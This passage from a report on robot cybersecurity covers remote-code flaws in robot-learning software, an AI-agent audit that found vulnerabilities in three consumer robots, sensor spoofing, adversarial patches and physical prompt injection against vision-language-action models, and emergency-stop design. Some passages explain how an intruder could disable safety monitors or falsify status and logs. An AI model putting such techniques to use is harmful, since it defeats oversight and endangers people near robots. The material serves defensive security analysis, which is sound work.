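NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) describes unsafe deserialization at both ends of that link in LeRobot versions up to 0.5.1. The link had no authentication or encryption, so anyone who could reach the server or the robot's program over the network could run code there. The Hacker News (2026) gave the flaw a score of 9.3 and noted that LeRobot had nearly 24,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest in the project, not the number of robots at risk. As of April 2026, the developers planned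 a fix for version 0.6.0, according to VPNCentral's *Hugging Face LeRobot flaw enables unauthenticated remote code execution*.

NVIDIA had the same kind of problem with Isaac-GR00T, its software for robots with learned controllers. In August 2025, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a remote attacker could run code with full administrative rights without logging in. Three months later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33183* (2025) recorded a code-injection flaw with a severity score of 7.8, which Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025120505* (2025) traced to the same component. The second flaw required local access, and NVIDIA has patched both.

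An attacker who exploits a flaw in this software gains control of the program that chooses the robot's actions, even if the rest of the robot is sound. This matters for oversight because an outside observer could mistake the attack for a model making bad decisions.

### Thirty-eight flaws found with an AI agent

Finding flaws like these used to require someone who understood both security and robots. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argued that AI has removed that requirement. They used an AI security agent called CAI to examine three consumer robots and reported 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical.

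| Robot | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Hypershell powered exoskeleton | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |

The team gave the agent only each robot's product name. The agent looked for ways to connect, tested for weaknesses, and built working demonstrations where feasible. People guided it throughout and stepped in for safety when the tests reached the manufacturers' cloud servers.

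The total of 38 includes several doubtful entries. Two concern compliance with European privacy law and have no CVSS score. Two more come from reading code, without a working demonstration, one appeared only once, and another is an assumption based on a chip's usual settings. The team also assigned the severity ratings itself. Removing the doubtful entries would still leave most of the critical ones, including those for robots that accepted control from anyone who connected.

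Of the three robots, the paper describes only the lawnmower as running ROS 2, and none of the nine flaws it lists for the lawnmower is in ROS 2. The flaws include a maintenance service that gave full administrative rights without a password, and credentials that were identical on every robot of the model. With those credentials and a poorly protected company server, the team could have sent commands to any of 267 connected lawnmowers. Authentication between ROS 2 nodes would not have prevented access through either the maintenance service or the shared credentials.

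It is less clear how much the agent reduced the skill required. The abstract refers to discoveries that would previously have taken months of specialised research, but the team estimates that traditional assessments of the three robots would take 33 hours of expert work, compared with about seven hours with the agent. That saving is useful but far smaller than a reduction from months to hours, and the team acknowledges that the figures were not controlled measurements. A separate human-led team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results.

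The study also had only experienced robot security researchers guiding the agent, so it can't establish that "anyone with access" to such tools could do the same. The team's account of the exoskeleton describes the researchers finding the flaws with the agent's support, which makes their contribution hard to separate from the agent's. However, many of the flaws were missing passwords and checks, which take little expertise to exploit. The work dates from around the end of 2025, so it probably understates what a current agent can do.

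The participating companies benefit from the conclusion that robots need better protection. Alias Robotics developed the agent and a defensive product called the Robot Immune System. A European Innovation Council project named after that product funded part of the research. Another co-author works for IOActive, which sells security assessments of robots and advertises them at the end of its own account of the study, *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026).

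That account also weakens the claim that the need for expertise used to protect robots. In 2017, IOActive researchers working without an AI agent found nearly 50 vulnerabilities of the same kinds in more than a dozen robots. Few people had looked for such flaws because each model takes time to learn and most have few users. An agent that can examine an unfamiliar robot in an afternoon makes obscure models worth examining too. That conclusion seems safer than the claim that skill no longer matters.

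Manufacturers may not respond when someone looks for security weaknesses. The team tried to contact all three, and Hypershell replied that it was not accepting outside security research. The team also chose not to request CVE identifiers, arguing that the CVE system did little to get products repaired. An owner who checks only CVE databases would therefore miss all 38 findings.

### What an intruder would control on the warehouse robot

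Suppose the warehouse robot's AI controller, safety monitor and motor controller node all run on one computer, and an intruder gains full administrative rights there. The operator can no longer rely on any of them. The intruder could stop the safety monitor or change the distance at which it slows the robot. The tablet's stop request would still arrive, but the program that handles it might not act on it. The status display could show a stationary robot while the wheels were turning, and the intruder could alter the logs that might later explain what happened, since they are on the same computer. Authentication between nodes would not help much, because the intruder could use the credentials stored there.

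An intruder can do less damage with only a limited account, or if the programs run on different computers. LeRobot, for example, allows the AI controller to run on a separate server. An intruder on that server could propose dangerous motions, but the safety monitor on the robot would still check them unless the intruder could also get from the server to the robot's computer.

A safety controller with its own processor and program may still be able to stop the motors after an intruder has taken over the main computer, but this separation is not enough if someone can easily change the controller's program. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* describes a MiR100 mobile robot whose safety controller still had its default password, so an intruder could have replaced the program and disabled the function that stops the robot when objects are nearby. The robot would still have navigated normally, so the change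 would have been hard to notice before an accident. According to AusCERT's *ESB-2021.3344* (2021), MiR robots shipped before June 2020 had such default passwords.

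## False sensor data and what a monitor can still trust

A safety monitor can work as designed and still allow a dangerous motion, because it checks each command against the robot's sensor readings. If the warehouse robot's lidar shows four metres of empty aisle while someone is standing one metre ahead, the monitor will let the robot drive on. Security researchers call it sensor spoofing when someone causes such a false reading deliberately.

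False readings can start in three places, and authentication protects against only one of them.

| Where the false reading starts | Example on the warehouse robot | Does authenticating messages help? |
|---|---|---|
| At the physical sensor | Someone uses a laser to hide a person from the lidar | No, because the genuine lidar sends the wrong distance |
| In a message from an outsider | A stranger's laptop publishes distances on the lidar's topic | Yes, because the monitor can reject messages that the lidar's node did not send |
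| In a component on the robot | Altered software inside the lidar leaves out an obstacle | No, because the component holds valid credentials |

The attacker also needs a different kind of access in each case. They must be near the robot or its route to deceive a sensor, and they need a network connection to send false messages. To alter a component, they need an earlier opportunity, such as a corrupted software update. Access control can at least limit the damage from an altered component, since a lidar that is allowed to publish only distances cannot send speed commands.

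### What a signature proves

A sender calculates a digital signature from a message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the secret key signed the message and nobody has changed it since. The check does not test whether the message is accurate, so a signed distance reading of four metres passes even if the true distance is one metre. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) confirmed on a real robot arm with SROS 2 switched on that authenticated data can differ from what the robot did.

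The same limit applies to signed software. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) point out in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* that a valid signature on a sensor's built-in software shows that the software is authentic, but not that it is harmless. Malicious code inserted before the manufacturer signs the software will pass every signature check.

Signatures are still useful because they block messages from the stranger's laptop, the easiest of the three attacks on an open network, and help an investigator work out which component sent a false reading.

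### Hiding an obstacle from a lidar

A lidar works by timing the reflections of its laser pulses, so light from another source can make it report objects that don't exist or miss ones that do. Missing a real object is usually more dangerous, since a robot that detects a nonexistent wall will normally stop.

The strongest evidence comes from cars. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues drove a real car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a roadside device interfered with the lidar. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The team gives 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the software detected the pedestrian every time at 20 to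 30 metres.

Some newer lidars authenticate incoming light by recognising a pattern in their own pulses. Manufacturers added this feature to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but it also makes spoofing harder. Against one such lidar at 60 km/h, the attack worked every time beyond 40 metres but only 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. The 50% figure is hard to interpret because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time at that range even without an attack. A more elaborate pattern might resist spoofing better, but Sato and colleagues note that it would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

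To test the attack with driving software in control, the team used a small automated vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, with an older lidar. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car, but under attack it drove into the mock car at 5 km/h. That is about walking pace and closer to the speed of a warehouse robot. The software did not control the car in the 60 km/h tests.

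The vehicle in Hallyburton and Pajic's study had a different problem, because its own lidar produced the false data. The manufacturer, Ouster, helped the researchers alter the sensor's software in a closed test environment, so the study doesn't show a flaw in Ouster's commercial products. The altered lidar reported a clear path, and the vehicle hit a traffic barrel even though it combined the lidar data with images from properly working cameras. The researchers demonstrated each effect once, so the study shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't give a success rate.

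### Giving a robot the wrong position

Many robots also use lidar for localisation, or working out where they are. The software compares successive scans to calculate how far the robot has moved between them. False points in the scans can make this calculation wrong. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reported the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) found in *D-SLAMSpoof* that places with many distinct surfaces, such as building interiors, are not safer, although researchers had expected them to be because they give the software more to match. In simulation, their attack produced a position error of at least three metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for an earlier method. They also tested it indoors on a real set of sensors resembling those of a mobile robot, and reported success rates near 100% against three localisation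 programs. Those rates came from running the programs 100 times on recorded data, which is weaker evidence than 100 separate physical attacks, and the sensors were not steering a robot.

A mirror can still mislead a lidar that recognises its own pulses. In a second study, *MirrorDrift* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues mounted one of these lidars on an electric wheelchair and took it along an outdoor course with a mirror beside the route. The three programs misjudged the wheelchair's position by 3.5 to 6.0 metres. The lidar could not reject the misleading reflections because they came from its own pulses. In simulation, the effect weakened considerably when the mirror was more than about three metres from the route.

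A wrong position estimate is dangerous in a different way from a hidden obstacle. A robot whose estimate is off by three metres may still detect a person in front of it. But if its monitor enforces a lower speed in certain aisles, the monitor may apply the limit for the wrong aisle and let the robot drive too fast.

Satellite positioning could provide a second estimate outdoors, though it seldom works well inside a warehouse. It can also be spoofed, and Feng and colleagues list false satellite signals among the ways to corrupt or disrupt a robot's localisation. None of the experiments described here tested such an attack, so their success rates don't measure how well satellite positioning would resist one.

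### Cameras and the models that interpret them

Attacks on cameras matter especially for robots with learned controllers, because many of these controllers choose actions directly from images. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, found that 29 of 58 recorded attacks involved perception or sensors. It also cautions that a physical attack has to keep working as the viewing angle, distance and lighting change, and a test on stored images may not show whether it does.

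Some attacks interfere with the sensor itself. *Phantom Menace* (2025) simulated attacks that use lasers, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound, six kinds on cameras and two on microphones, and then checked them on real robots. It found serious weaknesses that varied with the task and the model.

In other attacks, the camera works but the model misinterprets an accurate picture. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, tested seven kinds of adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead a model that sees it. In simulation, each reduced the success rate of OpenVLA, an open model for controlling robots, to 10% or less on four sets of tasks. The patches worked even on tasks they were not designed for. However, a failed task does not necessarily involve dangerous motion, since an arm that misses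 a cup may do no harm.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes placing misleading text where a robot's camera will see it, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, even with motion blur and changes in distance and lighting.

Authenticating the camera's messages would not help against an adversarial patch or a misleading sign, because the image is genuine and shows the scene accurately. A safety monitor that interprets the image with the same learned model as the robot may make the same mistake. A monitor that measures distances with a separate lidar would not be affected by the sign.

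### Comparing independent sensors

The most direct defence is to measure the same thing in two ways that are hard to falsify at the same time. Two lidars of the same model give limited protection, since one laser attack or one corrupted update may affect both. A lidar and a wheel sensor are better for checking motion, because the wheel sensor counts rotations and doesn't depend on light from the surroundings.

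Nagata and colleagues built a defence on this principle. It compares the movement calculated from lidar scans with the movement measured by the wheels or by inertial sensors, which register acceleration and rotation. If the two differ too much in direction or speed, the robot temporarily ignores the lidar position and navigates by the other sensors. In simulation, the defence detected 97% of what it should have (recall), and 96% of its alarms were correct (precision).

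These are good results, but precision depends on how common attacks are, so a precision of 0.96 does not mean that 96% of alarms in a real warehouse would be correct. If half of the checks in the test took place during an attack, the reported figures would imply a false alarm in about 4% of normal checks. At that rate, in a warehouse where only one check in a thousand took place during an attack, about 98% of alarms would be false, and the owner might switch the detector off. The researchers also found it difficult to choose the detector's settings for a route they did not know in advance.

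Even a perfect version of this defence would protect only the robot's estimate of its own movement. Wheel and inertial sensors cannot detect a person further down the aisle, so they offer no warning if an attacker hides that person from the lidar.

A program can also combine sensors without checking them against each other. Two of the three localisation programs in the mirror experiment combined lidar and inertial data, but their estimates of the wheelchair's position were still off by about 3.5 and 4.8 metres. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes how a hidden object can lead to a collision in systems where lidar dominates the combined result. If the software gives one sensor most of the weight, the others may do little to correct its errors.

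When two sensors measure the same quantity, a monitor can notice that they disagree but cannot tell from that alone which sensor is wrong. With three, it can take the majority view, provided no more than one is false. In general, outvoting *f* false sensors takes at least 2*f* + 1 sensors. An attacker who controls the computer that all the readings pass through can make every sensor appear to agree, so the number of sensors matters less than whether their data reach the monitor by separate routes.

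Some control methods are mathematically guaranteed to keep a robot safe under attack, but only under similar conditions. For instance, *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022) assumes that the untouched sensors provide enough information to work out the robot's state.

### Checking data against physics and the clock

A plausibility check tests whether a reading is physically possible. A shelf cannot move three metres between two scans, and a robot whose wheels are still should not be approaching a wall. These checks are easy to run and also catch ordinary faults, but an attacker can try to keep false data believable. The fake people that Hallyburton and Pajic added to lidar data had nearly the same point density as real people, so a density check could not reliably tell them apart. The researchers did not measure how well more advanced detectors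 would do.

Wang and colleagues use a more specific check to detect patches. Sensors in a robot arm's joints measure their angles. The software uses these angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then examines the learned model's internal representation of the image to find where the model locates the arm. A large difference between the two positions suggests that something is misleading the model. The team reports that this check detected attacks better than existing methods did, and also tested it on a real arm. Attacks that the researchers designed to avoid detection were less effective. The method relies on accurate joint readings, so it offers no protection if the false data come from the joint sensors.

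A freshness limit rejects data that are too old. Without one, a monitor might keep using the last clear scan after the lidar has failed, or accept an old recording that someone replays. A lidar typically produces a scan every 50 to 100 milliseconds, so the limit must be somewhat longer to avoid rejecting normal data. At one metre per second, a limit of 200 milliseconds lets the robot travel 20 centimetres on old data.

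The acceptable delay also depends on the robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) estimates that false sensor data can destabilise a four-legged robot in less than 50 milliseconds, while a wheeled robot can generally tolerate more than 500. Few of the studies it surveys tested four-legged robots directly, so these numbers are rough guides. They also cover only stability, and a wheeled robot can hit someone without losing its balance.

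A freshness limit catches missing data but not new data that are false. Hallyburton and Pajic's vehicle made an emergency stop when its altered lidar stopped sending data, but drove on when the lidar kept sending plausible data without the barrel in them.

Another option is a safety-rated laser scanner wired directly to a safety controller. Its signal does not pass through ROS or the main computer, so neither an outsider's ROS message nor an intruder on that computer can change it in transit. But a safety rating only limits how often faults cause equipment to fail dangerously. The experiments described here used general-purpose lidars, so they don't show how a safety-rated scanner would respond to a laser aimed at it.

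Surveys differ on how mature sensor defences are. *SoK*, a review of humanoid robot security by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), reports that several sensor attacks already have concrete countermeasures, including filtering and freshness tests. Sabouri rates defences for perception at only 3 to 5 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, compared with 7 to 9 for protections on communication links. Both assessments can be right, because a method can work in a laboratory long before manufacturers adopt it. Surve and colleagues add that researchers usually test a defence against one type of attack rather than against an attacker who deceives several sensors at once.

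### A clear path and a robot that has stopped moving

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving down an aisle at one metre per second, and its lidar reports nothing within four metres. Over the next 0.2 seconds, its wheel sensors show the speed falling to 0.1 metres per second, although the AI controller has not sent a command to slow down. A force sensor on the robot's front registers a push.

The monitor can infer that either the robot is not moving as commanded or some of its readings are false. Either is a good reason to request a stop. The monitor cannot yet infer that the lidar is wrong, and it has even less basis for inferring that someone is attacking the lidar.

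| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| An attack or a fault has hidden an obstacle from the lidar | A camera shows an object at a height that the lidar should detect |
| The lidar is working, but the obstacle is outside its view | A camera shows a low object, such as a pallet fork, below the laser beams |
| The lidar data are out of date | The latest scan is older than the freshness limit |
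| The wheel and force readings are false | The inertial sensor registers no braking, and the lidar shows the robot still moving |

The monitor can test the last explanation by using the lidar to measure motion. In half a second, the wall at the end of the aisle would get 50 centimetres closer if the robot were still travelling at one metre per second, but only 5 centimetres closer at 0.1 metres per second. A change of 5 centimetres would match the wheel reading that the robot has almost stopped, but would not explain why the lidar shows no obstacle. A change of 50 centimetres would mean that the two sensors' motion readings also conflict, and the inertial sensor can provide a third measurement. Slowing by 0.9 metres per second in 0.2 seconds is an average deceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared, which should be easy to detect.

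If all the messages carry valid signatures, a stranger without credentials probably did not send them, but a deceived lidar, an altered component and an ordinary fault would all remain possible. Even complete agreement between the wheel, force and inertial data would prove little if the readings pass through one computer that an intruder may control.

The monitor can request a stop without identifying which sensor is wrong, but by this point the robot may already have hit someone. The force sensor registers an obstacle only on contact, and the wheels slow down only once something resists them. To detect a hidden person in time, the robot needs a second sensor that covers the path ahead, and the monitor must stop the robot when that sensor detects someone, even if the lidar reports a clear path.

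## How a human stop command reaches the motors

A stop request from a person or a safety monitor can reach a robot's motors through a circuit or through software. Two red buttons can look alike even though one opens a circuit that cuts the motors' power and the other sends a message that a program has to receive and act on. A flaw in ROS or DDS can keep the message from working without affecting the circuit.

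### Emergency, protective and software stops

A person starts an emergency stop by hand to avert danger. Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives, describes it as the fastest possible shutdown of a machine. A safety device starts a protective stop, for example when someone steps on a pressure-sensitive mat or enters a laser scanner's field. Both stops normally go through dedicated safety hardware, and Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

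A software stop is an ordinary message or app command, like the one from the warehouse operator's tablet. Labeling an app's button "emergency stop" does not change the message's route.

Safety engineers treat the emergency stop, the most visible of these, as a backup. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, part of a manual for the South Korean company's robot arms, describes it as a complementary measure and not a safeguard. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, takes the same view in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*. Where the initial risk is medium or higher, it expects employers to rely mainly on safe design or safeguards such as barriers and scanners. An emergency stop works only after someone has noticed the danger, reached the button and pressed it. If that takes two seconds, a robot moving at one metre per second has travelled two metres. A learned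 controller can lengthen the delay, because the operator may not know at first whether an unusual motion is a mistake.

People programming a robot at close range often hold an enabling device, which permits motion only while they keep it pressed. OSHA describes a three-position version that stops the robot if the person either lets go or squeezes harder, since a startled person is likely to do one or the other. An enabling device is little help on a robot that works alone, because nobody is there to hold it.

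### The three stop categories

An international standard, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the motors' power.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | How the robot comes to rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Uncontrolled, as fast as the brakes allow |
| 1 | Stays on until the robot is still, then goes off | Controlled |
| 2 | Stays on during and after the stop | Controlled |

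In a category 0 stop, each joint of an arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. An arm reaching into a shelf could hit the shelf while stopping. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path as it slows, which is gentler, but the drives must keep working for a moment longer.

Category 2 is the least suitable for an emergency because the motors still have power and could start moving again. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules it out for any shutdown in case of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. Doosan Robotics also excludes a powered standstill for emergency stops, but permits one for protective stops in a form called safe stop 2, in which safety functions keep checking that the motors stay still. Category 2 alone does not require this check.

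The warehouse tablet's software stop most resembles a category 2 stop without that check. The wheels brake under software control, the power stays on, and only a program prevents the next motion command from taking effect.

### Safe torque off and the safety controller

A motor drive is an electronic unit that feeds current to a motor by rapidly switching transistors on and off. Safe torque off is a function in the drive that blocks the switching signals, so the motor cannot produce turning force. The engineering website Motion Control Tips describes it as a hardware function that overrides all software. The transistors therefore do not respond even if a program is still sending commands for full speed.

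The function also protects against its own faults. According to *Safe Torque Off (STO) and Safe Brake Control (SBC)*, a description from the drive manufacturer Synapticon, the drive has two independent safety channels, and the motor can turn only while both carry an active signal. A cut cable in either channel therefore stops the motor, just as pressing the button does.

A robot with safe torque off also needs brakes, because without torque a wheel coasts and an arm may fall under its own weight. On a joint that carries a load vertically, the brake has to close before the motor loses torque.

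In simple machines, a relay switches the two signals off. More complex machines use a safety controller, a small computer with its own processor and program that reads the stop buttons and safety scanners. SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept* describes the usual arrangement. When someone presses a latching stop button, which stays down until a person releases it, the external relay or safety controller switches off a 24-volt signal to the drive without the request passing through the robot's main computer.

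A category 1 stop can depend partly on ordinary software. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* allows the normal control system to slow the machine and does not count the slowing as safety-relevant. In such a design, the safety hardware guarantees only that the torque will be switched off at the end.

Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at one metre per second, and that either its software or its mechanical brakes can slow it by two metres per second every second. The safety controller cuts the torque half a second after someone presses the button. If the software slows the robot properly, it stops after 25 centimetres. If the software has crashed or an intruder controls it, the robot might cover 50 centimetres at full speed before losing torque and another 25 while the brakes act. The robot still stops, but it needs three times the distance, or more if the software speeds it up. Some safety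 controllers reduce this risk by checking that the speed is falling and cutting the torque early if it is not.

*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes the Raven II, a research robot for surgery that uses a separate safety processor alongside ROS. The robot's control software runs on ROS and calculates the motion of two arms, while the safety processor controls the brakes. Pressing the emergency stop button puts both the processor and the software into a stopped state. The processor also stops the robot if it no longer receives the software's heartbeat signal, which the software withholds on purpose when it detects a motor command above a safe limit.

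The separation is incomplete because the two sides exchange their status every millisecond over a USB link. In their hazard analysis, Alemzadeh and colleagues list a faulty link, incorrect software output and mechanical faults as possible reasons why the brakes might not hold after someone presses stop. These are causes to test for rather than failures the team observed, but they show that a separate processor can still depend on what the main computer sends it.

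### What a safety rating covers

Safety-rated stops come with a calculated rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that would leave the stop unable to work when needed. Doosan Robotics rates its emergency stop at 2.87E-8 dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 35 million hours, and its protective stop at 1.78E-7, or about one in 5.6 million hours.

At the emergency stop's rate, an arm running day and night would have one such failure about every 4,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 arms would have one about every four years. Engineers can't observe an arm for that long, so they calculate the rate from the expected failure rates of the parts and how the circuit combines them.

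The manual also gives each function a performance level from a to e, with e the highest. The emergency stop has level e and the protective stop has level d. The accompanying "Cat. 4" and "Cat. 3" describe the structure of the safety circuit and are unrelated to stop categories 0 to 2. The two kinds of category are easy to confuse, and an ABB robot manual, *Protective stop and emergency stop*, uses both in adjacent sentences to describe structure category 3 inputs that start a category 0 or 1 stop.

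According to Motion Control Tips, a circuit's performance level depends on its structure, the average time before its parts fail dangerously, how many of its own faults it can detect, and common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. An overheated cabinet that damages both safety channels would be a common-cause failure. The factors do not include deliberate interference.

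Attacks would be hard to include in the calculated failure rate because they have no steady hourly rate. If a manufacturer gave 1,000 robots the same safety-controller password, someone who learned it might be able to alter many of them in a day. The calculated rate would not change, since the hardware would be no more likely to wear out. A rating of one failure in 35 million hours is good evidence that the stop will survive ordinary faults, but it does not measure how well the stop would resist an intruder.

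### Four designs on the warehouse robot

The warehouse robot's designers could connect a stop button to the motors in several ways. The table applies if the drives have safe torque off and the robot has brakes.

| Design | Route of the request | If the middleware crashes | If an intruder controls the middleware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired stop | Button, wire, safety controller, drives | Works | Works, unless the intruder can also alter the safety controller |
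| Safety-rated network | Button, safety messages, safety controller, drives | Works | Works if the intruder cannot forge safety messages or alter the safety controller |
| App or ordinary wireless remote | Wireless link, program on the main computer, drives | Depends on whether that program uses the middleware | Unreliable |
| ROS message | Tablet's node, middleware, motor controller's node, drives | Fails | Unreliable |

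The hard-wired stop depends on the fewest parts. A button on the robot's body connects to the safety controller, which switches off the torque and closes the brakes. Its main drawback is that the operator has to reach a machine that may be moving. A category 1 version may also take longer to stop the robot if the main computer does not carry out the stop command, as in the calculation above.

A safety-rated network suits a site with many buttons and machines. *Robot stopping functions*, from an ABB safety manual, lists safety protocols alongside dedicated inputs as ways to trigger emergency and protective stops. Well-known safety protocols include PROFIsafe, openSAFETY and CIP Safety. They typically add a counter or time stamp and a checksum to each message, and the receiver stops the machine if messages arrive late, damaged or not at all. Safety messages can therefore share a cable with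 ordinary traffic, and jamming the network will cause a stop rather than prevent one. However, the checksum is meant to catch accidental damage and, unlike a digital signature, doesn't prove who sent the message, so these protocols need additional protection against forgery.

These safety protocols have usually stayed outside ROS. In *Using Safety Protocols with ROS*, a thread on the ROS forum, a developer asked for open-source packages that supported them, and nobody could name one. One respondent said that most ROS 1 applications they had seen kept safety separate from the rest of the system, partly because this made certification easier or even possible. Another cited a 2016 talk in which Theo Jacobs of Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, placed the operating system and middleware in a "sand box" above a separate safety-related layer. The thread is several years old, so it is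 better evidence of common practice at the time than of what software exists now.

Apps and wireless remotes vary more than the table shows. A stop request from a tablet usually travels over Wi-Fi to a program on the robot's main computer. If that program publishes the request in ROS, the stop fails when ROS fails. If the program signals the safety controller directly, the stop may survive a ROS crash, but an intruder who controls the computer can still discard the request. Some wireless remotes are safety-rated. Their receiver is wired to the safety controller, which stops the robot when the signal is lost. These remotes belong with the safety-rated network, even if they look like ordinary remote controls.

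A stop sent as a ROS message is the easiest kind to build, but also the weakest. Joe28965 (2022), a user of the question site Robotics Stack Exchange, pointed out that it gives no protection if the node responsible for the stop has crashed or was never running. Another program could also publish motion commands directly to the wheels, by accident or on purpose, and the motor controller would then receive conflicting instructions.

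The user Joe28965 thought that a five-kilogram robot moving at less than one metre per second did not need an emergency stop, but that nobody should rely on ROS to keep a 1,000-kilogram robot safe. At one metre per second, the lighter robot has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy and the heavier one has 500. For a 100-kilogram robot, the user's team had used safety-rated lidars, a safety controller and electromagnetic brakes that engage when they lose power.

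ROS can still be useful in a hardware stop if the safety controller sends it information. The person who asked the question had noticed that the software could keep requesting motion while the brakes held the wheels. This can overheat the motors, and the robot could lurch forward when the brakes release. Another participant therefore advised sending the ROS controller a status message when the safety hardware has stopped the robot. If this message fails to arrive, the restart may be rough, but the brakes will already have closed.

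### Blocked stops and the Vision 60

A stop is blocked when someone requests it and the robot does not respond. If a person steers the robot directly, a lost connection may also end its motion, because no new commands arrive. A robot with an AI controller can continue its task after the operator loses contact, so a blocked stop may leave it moving without human control.

Ghost Robotics' four-legged Vision 60 is the clearest recent example of a robot whose stop command an outsider could interfere with. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published in July by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app.

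- CVE-2026-12989, with a severity score of 8.7, left the robot's controls open without a login to anyone on its internal Wi-Fi. The exposed functions included movement, sensor settings and the emergency-stop command.
- CVE-2026-12991, also scored at 8.7, allowed someone on the local network to disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.
- CVE-2026-12990, scored at 7.7, allowed a second person with a modified app to join a session, watch the video and partly control the robot without the operator noticing.

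The second of these flaws matters most for stopping the robot, because an operator who has lost the connection can't send a stop request through the app. Industrial robot safety already has a principle against such takeovers, which OSHA calls single point of control. Under this principle, when one source of control starts the robot's motion, no other source can override it.

INCIBE did not report how the Vision 60 behaves when it loses contact with its operator, or whether it also has a hard-wired stop that someone standing next to it could still use. The advisory therefore shows that the app's stop was unreliable, but not that the robot was impossible to stop.

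There is no confirmed fix. INCIBE's CVE record labels a link "patch", but the link leads to the advisory, and the record's solution field lists no solution. On 4 December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. still listed the vulnerability as unfixed, based on the same advisory. In July, CISA's assessment in the CVE record noted no known exploitation.

An earlier set of Vision 60 flaws had similar effects. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) reported that the link between the robot and its control tablet had no encryption or authentication, so an outsider could impersonate the tablet and take full control. This flaw, scored at 9.2, affected both Wi-Fi and mobile network connections. Two others, scored at 8.7 and 7.0, gave access through the robot's physical ports and through credentials stored in the app. The advisory also noted that the robot ran ROS 2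 without authentication by default, so anyone on its network could read all its data.

INCIBE listed no solution for those flaws either. They concern version 0.27.2 of the Vision 60, while the 2026 flaws concern version 5.5.0 of the app, so the version numbers do not show whether Ghost Robotics fixed the earlier flaws.

### Stops triggered without cause

An outsider who can send a valid stop command can also halt a robot that is working properly. The open emergency-stop command on the Vision 60 allowed this. The warehouse robot would usually only lose time, but a legged robot may fall when its motors lose power. People who see many false stops may also start to ignore them or look for ways to disable them.

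Interrupting a robot during surgery can affect the patient. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013. Of 536 system errors that the robots detected during operations, 488 led the surgical team to restart the robot, convert the operation to another method or reschedule it. These were malfunctions, not attacks, but an attack that halted the robot could force the same choices.

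*To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) showed that an outsider on the network could trigger the Raven II's software stop without cause and keep it from resetting. The weakness was in the link from the surgeon's console, not in ROS. The robot's separate safety processor could not prevent this, because it stops the robot whenever the software reports danger, even if an outsider provoked the report. Making a stop easier to trigger reduces the risk of missed stops but leads to more false ones.

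Authentication can reduce that problem by rejecting requests from unknown senders. The team recommended it as a minimum for every remotely operated robot on a public network. They also tested encrypting the Raven II's traffic, using a separate computer between the surgeon's console and the robot. Encryption used about three megabytes of extra memory and did not noticeably increase processor load. However, they warned that encrypting and authenticating the video could slow it too much, and neither measure prevents someone from flooding the network.

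### Changed safety settings

If someone changes a safety setting, the robot still works normally, but the change affects when or whether it stops. For example, they might cut a distance limit from two metres to a few centimetres. An operator will notice a false stop immediately and a blocked stop when they press the button, but may not notice a changed setting until a person is in the robot's way.

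In August 2017, Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of IOActive showed that a remote attacker could change the safety settings of a Universal Robots arm and disable emergency functions, as SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reported. Universal Robots had not yet fixed the flaws, about seven months after learning of them. Rethink Robotics, which made the Baxter robot, appeared to have fixed the flaws in its own product, but the researchers had not tested the new version. The researchers knew of no attacks on robots outside research.

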